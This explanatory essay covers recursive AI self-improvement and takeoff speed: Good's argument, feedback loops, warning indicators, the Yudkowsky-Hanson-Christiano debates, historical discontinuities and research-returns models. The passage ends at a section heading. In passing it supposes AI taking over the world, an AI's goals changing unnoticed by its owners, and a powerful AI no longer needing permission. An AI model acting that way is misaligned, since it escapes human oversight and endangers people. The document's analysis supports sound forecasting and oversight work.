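# How fast AI could improve itself, and whether there would be warning

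## What self-improvement means and what would count as a warning

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback process in which AI systems contribute to making better AI systems, which then contribute more to making the next. The computer scientist John Thickstun points out in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) that a weak form has gone on for years, since programmers use each generation of models to write code for the one after. How strong the feedback can get remains an open question. It might speed up progress greatly or only a little, or it might die out. If it compressed years of AI progress into months or less, the result would be an *intelligence explosion*, as defined in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level, and it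 is called fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

Fortune reports that some AI companies apply "recursive self-improvement" to any help that AI gives in improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job alone. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the broad sense, which has the advantage of implying nothing about speed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that runs through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure, so the process does not require a program that rewrites its own code. The paper adds that a growing AI share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained loop.

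"Intelligence explosion" also has a stricter sense. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder case, where AI keeps accelerating AI progress with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Two people with the same forecast can therefore disagree about whether an explosion is likely because they define the term differently.

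### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which looks shrewd today, and held that human survival depended on building it early. His best-known line calls it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many quotations leave out that condition, but Scribner (2026) includes it in *What "RSI"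 means*.

The argument assumes, without saying so, that making a better machine takes only intellectual work. Much of the work is intellectual, such as developing ideas, doing mathematics and writing code. But a developer also has to run very large numbers of chips for weeks or months to find out how well an idea works, and a cleverer designer would still have to wait for those runs to finish.

Good's argument also assumes, as Ord observes, that the step repeats, with the first machine building a second, the second a third, and so on. Whether that works depends on the method people used to build the first machine. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) calls a method "extendible" if it can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, since researchers can refine the learning algorithm or train for longer. Copying a human brain neuron by neuron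 probably does not, because a more faithful copy would not be more intelligent than the original.

Most of the dispute is over a further assumption, that the steps do not get too hard. Chalmers calls it the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also shows how it could fail. If one generation gains 10 per cent over its predecessor, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, even infinitely many generations end up only about 21 per cent above the starting point. If the gain stays at 10 per cent, 25 generations multiply the starting level by nearly eleven. Both cases satisfy Good's premises as he wrote them, which is why Cunningham and colleagues reject his word "unquestionably". The philosopher David Thorstad goes further in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), where he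 argues that the whole idea rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

Chalmers partly answers this by arguing that the thesis need not hold for all possible systems or at every level of intelligence, because a hundred or so sizeable steps might be enough to reach superintelligence. That is a fair point, but whether AI can take that many steps has to be measured rather than settled by logic, and a few good steps will not be enough evidence. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that gains over a limited number of generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

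Chalmers also distinguishes the ability that drives its own growth from the abilities that people care about. Programming skill might explode, but skill at science, weapons design or persuasion would grow only to the extent that it correlates with programming skill, so an explosion could be narrow.

### How developers make a model, and where AI can help

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than a hundred experts, describes the stages of developing a model. Developers first collect a huge number of examples from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. AI can filter this material and also write more of it, which is called "synthetic data".

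The next stage is *pretraining*. The model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. It predicts the data, and the training program adjusts the connections to reduce its errors over billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. An AI system can write and debug the training code and look for algorithms that reach the same result with less computing, or a better result with the same amount, but it cannot replace the chips.

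Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, and post-training then prepares it for a particular job. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a good score. Sometimes human raters give the score. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the code passes its tests. Automatic checks suit self-improvement well because an AI system can generate attempts and learn from them without human involvement. AI can also build the practice environments.

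Last, developers wrap the model in software called *scaffolding*, which gives it memory, tools and a way to plan. This turns the model into an *agent* that pursues a goal over many steps. Scaffolding is ordinary code, so an agent can rewrite it in an afternoon. The developers then deploy the finished system, either outside the company or only within it.

Each of these stages involves both carrying out work and deciding what work to do, and Good's machine would have to do both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* in June 2026 that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remained much weaker at choosing goals.

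### Three loops and how long each takes

Everything so far concerns software. AI could also improve through better chips or more chips, which Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats as separate feedback loops with very different delays.

In the *software feedback loop*, AI improves algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. The main delay is training a new leading model, which Forethought estimates takes about three months; post-training improvements take much less time. In the *chip technology loop*, AI does the research and design work of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC. Factories then have to adopt the new designs and produce a useful stock of chips, which takes many months. In the *chip production loop*, AI and robots build and run the factories, and even mine the raw materials. Building a new factory takes years.

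Forethought expects automation to arrive in the same order, first in software, then in chip design, then in chip production. Software work is entirely digital, and AI companies can train AI on their own workflows. Chip design depends on physical experiments and on specialist knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices. Chip production needs advanced robots.

Ord calls the time taken by one trip round a loop its *generation time*. He extends the range at both ends, from seconds for a change of scaffolding to decades for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips. The very short loops are less alarming than they sound, because an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding without changing the model inside would probably soon run out of improvements.

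Generation time also affects what outsiders would see during an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in three years, but each new model still takes three months to train. It would produce two models in that time, each ahead of the last by what used to be eighteen months of progress. Ord lists these larger steps as one of the dangers, because society would lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of systems of intermediate power.

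### Fast, discontinuous, surprising

That example shows how easy it is to confuse three properties of progress. Progress is *fast* if little time passes between one level of ability and a much higher one. It is *discontinuous* if it contains a capability jump, a rise that is large compared with the earlier trend. Whether it is *surprising* depends on what observers knew and expected. None of these implies the others. For example, AI has improved fast for years along fairly steady trends, and a developer that opens a data centre ten times the size of its last one might get a capability jump that anyone who had read the building permits expected.

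How fast progress looks depends partly on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo rating scale, but that scale is logarithmic. Ord notes that the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Counting the months between two named abilities avoids this problem, as does expressing a jump as the number of years it would have taken at the earlier pace.

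AI progress can come as a surprise even without a jump in the underlying trend. A common measure of AI is the *time horizon*: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a system completes half the time. Anthropic gives task lengths of about four minutes for its model of March 2024, an hour and a half for its model a year later, and twelve hours for its model a year after that. A manager who asked every March whether AI could do a full day's work, eight hours, would get the answers no, no and yes. The change would seem sudden to the manager because the trend passed eight hours between the last two checks.

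Somebody who watched the trend instead would have done better, though not perfectly. In March 2025, going from an hour and a half to eight hours required about 2.4 more doublings. At the earlier pace of one doubling every seven months, that would have taken until August 2026, and at the newer pace of four months, until around January 2026, so a modest error about the pace moves the date by seven months. The date also depends on the user, since someone who needs a system to succeed nineteen times in twenty has to wait longer than someone content with one in two.

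Secrecy is another source of surprise. Suppose the time horizon of a company's AI systems doubles every four months, and the company releases each advance four months after its staff begin to use it. When the staff have a system with an eight-hour horizon, the public has one with a four-hour horizon. If progress inside the company then speeds up to a doubling every month, four months later the staff have a system with a 128-hour horizon, more than three working weeks. The public has just received the eight-hour system, exactly on the old trend, and has no sign that anything has changed.

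The delay in this example is invented, but companies do use models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's chart of its own code output marks both when staff gained access to Claude Mythos Preview and when the model was released. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders being able to see it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outsiders know particularly little about systems in internal use.

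### Leading indicators, prediction and detection

A warning has to come from a *leading indicator*, a measurement that moves before a capability jump, early enough to act on. People in a position to act must be able to see it. The indicator's *lead time* is the interval between the signal and the jump. The lead time has to be longer than the total time it takes to make the measurement, pass it on, believe it and respond.

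A fixed alarm threshold gives less warning when AI improves faster, which is just when warning matters. Suppose a government worries about a time horizon of 160 hours, a working month, and sets its alarm at 20 hours, three doublings earlier. If the horizon doubles every four months, the alarm gives a year's notice, but if it doubles every month, the alarm gives only three months. At the faster rate, if companies report once a quarter and a model passes 20 hours the day after a report, the government finds out at about the time the model reaches 160. Lowering the alarm to 5 hours would add two doublings of warning but cause more false alarms.

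A signal can help predict a jump, by showing beforehand that one is likely, or detect one that has already begun. Chan and colleagues ask for different data for each purpose. To judge how likely a software-driven explosion is, they want to know how much the need for chips, data and long training runs slows research, and how much extra progress additional research effort produces. To detect the start of one, they would track the share of research contributions that AI produces and how fast algorithms are improving.

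Detection seems easier because the evidence already exists inside a company, but it leaves less time to respond, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance. They also concede that nobody has yet defined an intelligence explosion precisely enough to test for one. Early acceleration is also ambiguous. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. An observer could detect the acceleration but could not tell from those three figures whether it would continue for years or soon stop. Ord shows that returns over any finite period do not determine the eventual course.

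Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with automatic checks. These figures would be easy to produce, and a steady fall would show that the self-improvement loop was speeding up. Regulators would also need to measure how much AI improves with each generation, which generation times don't show.

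## Arguments from reasoning and from the history of technology

Until AI systems could do useful research, nobody could measure how much they sped it up, so people argued about takeoff from reasoning and from history. The best-known exchange was a 2008 blog debate between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky described the outcome he called "FOOM", in which he expected one AI system to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours and then produce technology that would take people decades to develop. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with various people improving various technologies over decades or longer.

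### A loop that dies out or runs away

Yudkowsky's argument was about what happens when a process of improvement starts to improve itself. Evolution produced human brains, and human brains produced science, but scientists never redesigned the brain. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be redesigning its equivalent of a brain. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a 2008 passage in which he compared this to folding a chain of equations in on itself. He thought self-improvement should either peter out quickly or explode, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

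Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones, the reaction dies away when *k* is below 1 and grows when *k* is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes. He had that much time only because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. If all of them had come out at once, with the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay slowed the growth more than a thousandfold. Ord's generation time similarly affects how fast AI improves.

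For AI, *k* stands for the return on intelligence that a system reinvests in making itself more intelligent. If each gain takes ten times as much effort as the last, *k* is well below 1 and the result is what Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose that 1,000 units of work produce an improvement equal to their base-10 logarithm, which is 3. Reinvesting those 3 units raises the improvement to 3.0013, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing. A *k* slightly above 1 would give steady exponential growth like that of the world economy. Yudkowsky expected a *k* far above 1, with short delays. He pointed out that an AI choosing between investments would prefer quick ones, because a gain of 0.1 per cent an hour, reinvested, multiplies the starting amount by about 6,300 in a year. So he expected it to rewrite its code before it built any chip factories.

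His evidence for high returns came largely from human evolution. He argued that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it did from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The process of random variation and selection, without foresight, hardly changed over that time, so a roughly steady effort produced steady or slightly accelerating gains. If the effort had grown with each gain, as it would for minds that redesign themselves, progress would have accelerated explosively.

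This argument assumes that improving a mind stays only moderately difficult, and a single lineage is thin evidence for that. Yudkowsky named some of the problems himself. Selection for intelligence probably strengthened over the period, which could hide diminishing returns. There is also a selection effect, since nobody is around to notice on planets where intelligence never evolved. The fossil record also stops at humans, and AI developers need to know how hard improvement is beyond that point. Yudkowsky replied that human brains look poorly designed for modern work. They evolved to make bows and arrows, and most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. That is a good reason to expect room for improvement, but it is little evidence of how fast anyone could make those improvements.

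The claim that a loop must either die out or run away is also incomplete, because it holds only for a closed loop. AI development is not closed, since people, money and chips keep arriving from outside. Suppose each unit of progress leads, through better AI, to half a unit of further progress. One unit from human researchers then yields 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which adds up to two. If the fraction is nine tenths, the total is ten, and if it is 99 hundredths, the total is a hundred. Progress could therefore become very fast before the loop became self-sustaining. Before Fermi's reactor became self-sustaining, the neutron level similarly rose and then settled at a higher value each time his team pulled the control rod out a few inches. People watching AI might get a similar warning if the fraction rose gradually.

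### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same question into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). As the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* sets it out, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals *optimisation power* divided by *recalcitrance*:

dI/dt = O / R

Optimisation power, O, is the effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance, R, is how hard the system is to improve. If people supply a constant effort and recalcitrance is constant, intelligence rises linearly. If the system supplies the effort, in proportion to its own intelligence, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also falls as intelligence rises, then in the formula, intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. But if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the extra effort and growth is linear again, so Good's loop can be fully closed without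 producing an explosion.

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate one likely, partly because recalcitrance might be low due to "overhangs", meaning existing resources an AI could use, such as idle computers or all the text on the internet. A critical commentary on the chapter, also titled *Superintelligence 6*, judged his case for faster takeoffs weak because overhangs give a one-off gain and developers had probably used them up already. The objection about content looks stronger now that developers routinely train models on data from across the internet. Without the overhangs, the case rests on a huge increase in optimisation power. In Bostrom's account, this comes first from people putting more effort into a promising project, and then from the system taking over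 most of its own improvement.

Another objection is that intelligence has no unit, so it makes little sense to calculate its rate of change. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* replies that Bostrom's book presents his equations as illustrations. One of his curves goes to infinity after eighteen months, and he warned that its assumptions would fail near the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner. This reply is fair to Bostrom, but it also means that the formula gave no reason in 2014 to expect one speed over another, since nobody had measured recalcitrance.

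### Many small innovations

Hanson objected less to the idea of fast growth than to the idea that it would start in one place. He doubted that a small team, with resources tiny on a global scale, would find one big innovation in AI software and, with its AI, quickly leave everybody else behind. He describes this scenario in a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

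Hanson's main reason was that complicated things rarely improve that way. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he argued that academics like to reduce a subject to a simple essence, while organisms and industries progress through many small improvements. He expected the same of intelligence. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he added that very lumpy advances and techniques that improve abilities across the board are both rare, and that powerful techniques seldom stay secret within one project for long. He put the chance of the whole scenario at much less than 1 per cent. That scenario also includes the AI's goals changing radically without its owners noticing, so the figure is not his estimate for fast progress alone.

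Hanson also made a forecast from a historical model. He treated foraging, farming and industry as successive eras of growth, each much faster than the one before, and extended the series to a next era in which the world economy would double in between a month and a year. The economy as a whole would speed up, with no single AI project in control of it.

In the 2008 debate, Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against the same history. Yudkowsky held that the deepest changes altered the process of improvement itself, as sexual reproduction did in evolution and science did in human culture. Hanson inferred that such changes should coincide with the biggest accelerations in growth, but he thought they had not. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little to improve harvests. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times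 and places without starting an industrial revolution. Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant the theory to predict material growth, because a larger harvest is not the same as faster improvement in design. Hanson answered that a theory with no usable link to the historical record needed other data to support it. This objection was fair, and Yudkowsky's 2013 treatment of human evolution partly answers it.

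Yudkowsky's other reply was about which precedent to use. Hanson compared AI to farming and industry. The inventor Ray Kurzweil compared it to the steady improvement of computer chips, and one online commenter compared it to prophecies of a new world, which have a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky argued that extrapolating from similar cases works well for this year's Christmas shopping, which closely resembles last year's, but poorly for something that differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other. He wrote that disputes of this kind tend to end with someone insisting on their own set of comparisons and refusing to argue further.

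Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about human origins. Yudkowsky attributed most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better mental algorithms. Hanson thought the research showed that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear change in its architecture.

Even if Hanson was right about small innovations, they can arrive quickly. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, participants cut the training time fifteenfold with 21 innovations, which sped up training by an average of about 14 per cent each. None required a grand insight. An AI system that could find thousands of such improvements would greatly speed up progress. Hanson's premise counts against one project leaping ahead on a single idea, but it gives much less reason to doubt that a whole industry, or a company with enough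 AI researchers, could accelerate.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, made a different argument for gradual change in a February 2018 blog post. He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already be transforming the world. If a developer could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone could have made enormous profits six months earlier by spending half as much on a weaker system. Christiano applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, and expected AI that was mediocre at it to arrive before AI that was great at it.

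Christiano also proposed a test, by which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. The word "slow" is misleading, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, and the takeoff would fall into Bostrom's moderate category. Christiano warned that society would have only a few years to respond and could easily fail. He has put the chance of a fast takeoff, by this test, at about 30 per cent.

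Daniel Kokotajlo, working with the research group AI Impacts, looked for precedents for a fast takeoff in this sense, meaning past periods in which world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. One candidate was the 300 years after 1300, when output doubled. It had not doubled over the 1,200 years just before, but only because it fell between 1100 and 1300. It had doubled over an earlier stretch of 1,200 years, so the case does not qualify. Christiano chose the threshold to be faster than would be expected from history, and he thinks the closest parallel is probably the agricultural revolution sped up ten thousand times.

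Human evolution is the obvious counterexample to gradual progress. Chimpanzees share most of the human design but have far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. Christiano answered that evolution was not optimising for the ability to build technology. Properties that a process is not optimising for can change abruptly, he argued, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness and so should achieve it in smaller steps.

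In a 2021 reply, Yudkowsky objected that this explains the leap away without explaining how intelligence works. In his view, human evolution still showed that a small change in design can open up a huge range of abilities. He also denied that a design with 95 per cent of the technology need have even 10 per cent of the effect. The Wright brothers' prototypes did not fly 80 per cent as well as their Flyer, and no earlier bomb had a tenth of the atomic bomb's power. He argued that the stage when AI is mediocre at improving itself might last a month, or an hour, because a nuclear reactor with a *k* of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a *k* of 1.001.

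Both men could accept that weaker versions come first, but they disagreed about how long those versions would be around and how much the economy would use them. Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep world output near its old trend until a powerful AI no longer needed anyone's permission. If he was right, a takeoff could count as fast by Christiano's test even though AI had improved smoothly inside the laboratories. Output is also a poor warning signal, because it changes only after firms have adopted a technology, and an AI company could reach dangerous capabilities well before then.

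### Intelligence and its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He thought it misunderstood both intelligence and the behaviour of self-improving systems. According to the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet held that general intelligence does not exist and that a brain works only as part of a system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He held that the environment is currently the limit on human intelligence, most of which sits outside the brain, in civilisation. On this view, improving the brain or its artificial equivalent on its own would not achieve much.

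He also argued that self-improving systems are held back by bottlenecks, diminishing returns, and resistance from their surroundings. His main example was science. Each discovery gives scientists better tools for the next, and the number of scientists has grown enormously, yet he judged scientific progress to be roughly linear.

Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) addressed Chollet's remark that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as an almost supernatural power. Yudkowsky thought this was a good description of how humans would look to a chimpanzee. He also noted that programs had recently become much better at the board game Go, very quickly, without recursive self-improvement, so abilities could rise fast even if Chollet was right about recursion. Yudkowsky had already given the obvious answer to the argument from science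 in 2013, which is that scientists have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, but an AI could.

Chollet is right that the environment limits what a system can learn, since a system cannot learn chemistry from a world with no chemistry in it. But his argument holds only if the environment stays fixed, or is at least hard to improve. Programming environments are neither fixed nor hard to improve, because code can be checked automatically. The argument is stronger for laboratory work, because an experiment on living cells cannot run faster than the processes in the cells.

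### Jumps in the history of technology

All these arguments relied on history, mostly on a few favourite examples. AI Impacts tried to be more systematic in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Its researchers used their own knowledge, online searches and outside suggestions to find technologies whose progress seemed to have jumped. They then chose something to measure in each case and collected the historical record. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the price of books.

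The researchers measured each jump by how many years early the new level arrived. In their example, a technology that has been improving by two units a year goes from 600 units to 800 in five years. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the jump counts as 95 years. They counted jumps of at least ten years, called those of at least 100 years "large", and judged by eye whether each was "robust", meaning clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

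The study found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Many of the trends were too short or noisy for a departure from them to mean much. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
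| *SS Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of crossing with a weapon | about 500 |
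| YBCO superconductor | 1987 | Temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Several of the jumps happened when a technology that had been improving steadily crossed a threshold. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the transatlantic flight this way. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903 but could not fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic. If the Wright brothers' first plane had had the range, its speed would have put it only about six years ahead of the ships. By the time planes had the range, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the record liners, so the transatlantic speed record took in all those years of progress at once. Missiles are a clearer example, because an unpowered projectile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Grace notes that anyone who followed rocket speeds could have forecast the jump.

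Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor both came with advances in basic science. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The superconductor worked at over 90 degrees above absolute zero, although theorists had understood their best theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 degrees.

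A few of the ten look more like whims. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The Paris Gun, used mainly to frighten people, could shell a city from 75 miles away. It may have been feasible long before anyone wanted one. The 16 trends that measured a feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. This somewhat supports Christiano's view that progress is smoother in the things people care about most, although Grace lists the effect of directed effort among the questions still to check.

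Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, anyone who sees a jump in AI should expect further fast progress.

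### What the base rate is worth

The study estimates that a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of a large, robust jump in any one year, but that such jumps supplied about 14 per cent of all progress because each was so large. The first figure is relevant to whether AI will jump next year, while the second is the better starting point for estimating whether AI will pass a particular level, such as human-level research ability, in the middle of a jump.

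Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts (2019), which describes the method, warns that this heavily skewed the sample. About a third of the researchers' trends contained a large, robust jump, whereas the independent researcher Nuño Sempere estimated about four in fifty from his own list of fifty technologies.

The study also counted only jumps worth at least ten years of progress, which is a very coarse measure for AI. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every seven months, ten years of progress would multiply it about 145,000 times, from an hour to some seventy working years. The study included two trends in AI, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around 2012, and found no ten-year jump in either. That does not rule out a jump worth two or three years, which would matter a great deal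 to a government.

None of the 38 technologies did its own research, so the base rate shows how often jumps occur when people do the research, not how a technology progresses once it helps to improve itself. An intelligence explosion also does not require a jump in this sense, because progress can be fast without being discontinuous.

Whether the *Great Eastern* looks like a sudden jump in ship size depends on the growth curve an observer expects. Measured against exponential growth, the ship was about 400 years early. But British warships had been growing along an accelerating curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and measured against that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep growing along that curve, and on many measures it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*. Accelerating growth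 can be real and still reach a limit that an observer could not predict from the curve.

### How the predictions have fared

By the end of 2026, no AI project had taken off in weeks or hours in the way Yudkowsky described in 2008. Hanson was closer on this point, since the leading systems come from large companies with vast stocks of chips rather than from a small team with a clever idea. He did worse on the route to advanced AI. He had expected computer emulations of scanned human brains to come first, which Astral Codex Ten now considers less likely. Yudkowsky has said that AI in the 2010s scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued in his debate with Hanson.

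People still disagree about whether a few big insights or many small ones drove that progress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the language model GPT-4 as better than GPT-3 in a hundred little ways. But both models use the transformer, a network design based on one fairly simple idea, and much of the improvement came from extra computing power.

Chollet expected self-improving systems to make linear progress at best. So far progress has sped up, with AI time horizons doubling in less time than before. This counts against his view but does not refute it, because developers also spent much more on chips and staff over the same years, and those inputs came from outside the self-improvement loop.

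Christiano's expectation about weaker versions has held up well. Anthropic's time horizons rose in steps, with a useful model at each one. AI that is mediocre at self-improvement had also arrived by June 2026, when Claude was good at running experiments but weak at choosing goals. That stage has already lasted longer than the month Yudkowsky suggested, although he could reply that the month should be counted only from when a system is close to the threshold. Christiano's test based on world output has no result yet. Output is growing by about 3 per cent a year, which would double it in about 23 years.

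## Growth models and the returns to research

Bostrom's formula divided effort by recalcitrance, which nobody had measured. Economists have a more specific equation for how research effort turns into progress, and historical data can at least roughly pin down its terms. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Chan and colleagues write it for AI software as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

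A is the quality of AI software. It is easiest to think of as efficiency, so that A doubles when developers can get the same result with half the computing power. E is research effort, which can be thought of as a number of equally good researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well the work of many researchers adds up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only about 41 per cent faster, because some of them duplicate each other's work or find it hard to coordinate.

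The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

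### Evidence that ideas get harder to find

The main evidence on the returns to research comes from outside AI. Chan and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, for the finding that keeping progress at the same rate in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has required much more research labour over time. The economy as a whole fits the same pattern. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, notes that economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

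An intelligence explosion is still possible if ideas get harder to find, because it depends on how much harder they get for each gain. In the podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman compares a millionfold increase in computing performance with an 18-fold increase in the research labour that the chip industry needed. That is about 20 doublings of performance for about 4.2 doublings of labour, or nearly five for each. Eth and Davidson report about seven doublings for each doubling of cumulative research spending for computer hardware in general, and about five for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both figures may be somewhat too high.

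Chips nevertheless improved at a fairly steady exponential rate, because doubling a chip's speed did not double the number of chip designers. If AI did all the research on AI software, better software would mean more researchers.

### Closing the loop

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Research effort is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the growth equation gives:

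growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The *returns to research effort*, r, are the ratio λ/β. This is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. As software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1, stays the same if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1.

Eth and Davidson illustrate the threshold with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much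 work as the last.

Here r always means the ratio λ/β, but Ord uses the letter for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The ratio and the exponent are always on the same side of 1 but usually differ. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, for example, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.05.

The step E = kA is most convincing when A measures how efficiently an AI system runs. If A measures how efficiently developers can train one, better software gives them more capable AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to A, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Ord points out that a model based on efficiency describes an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence. He regards such a model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that brought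 larger gains.

### A case that accelerates and a case that fades

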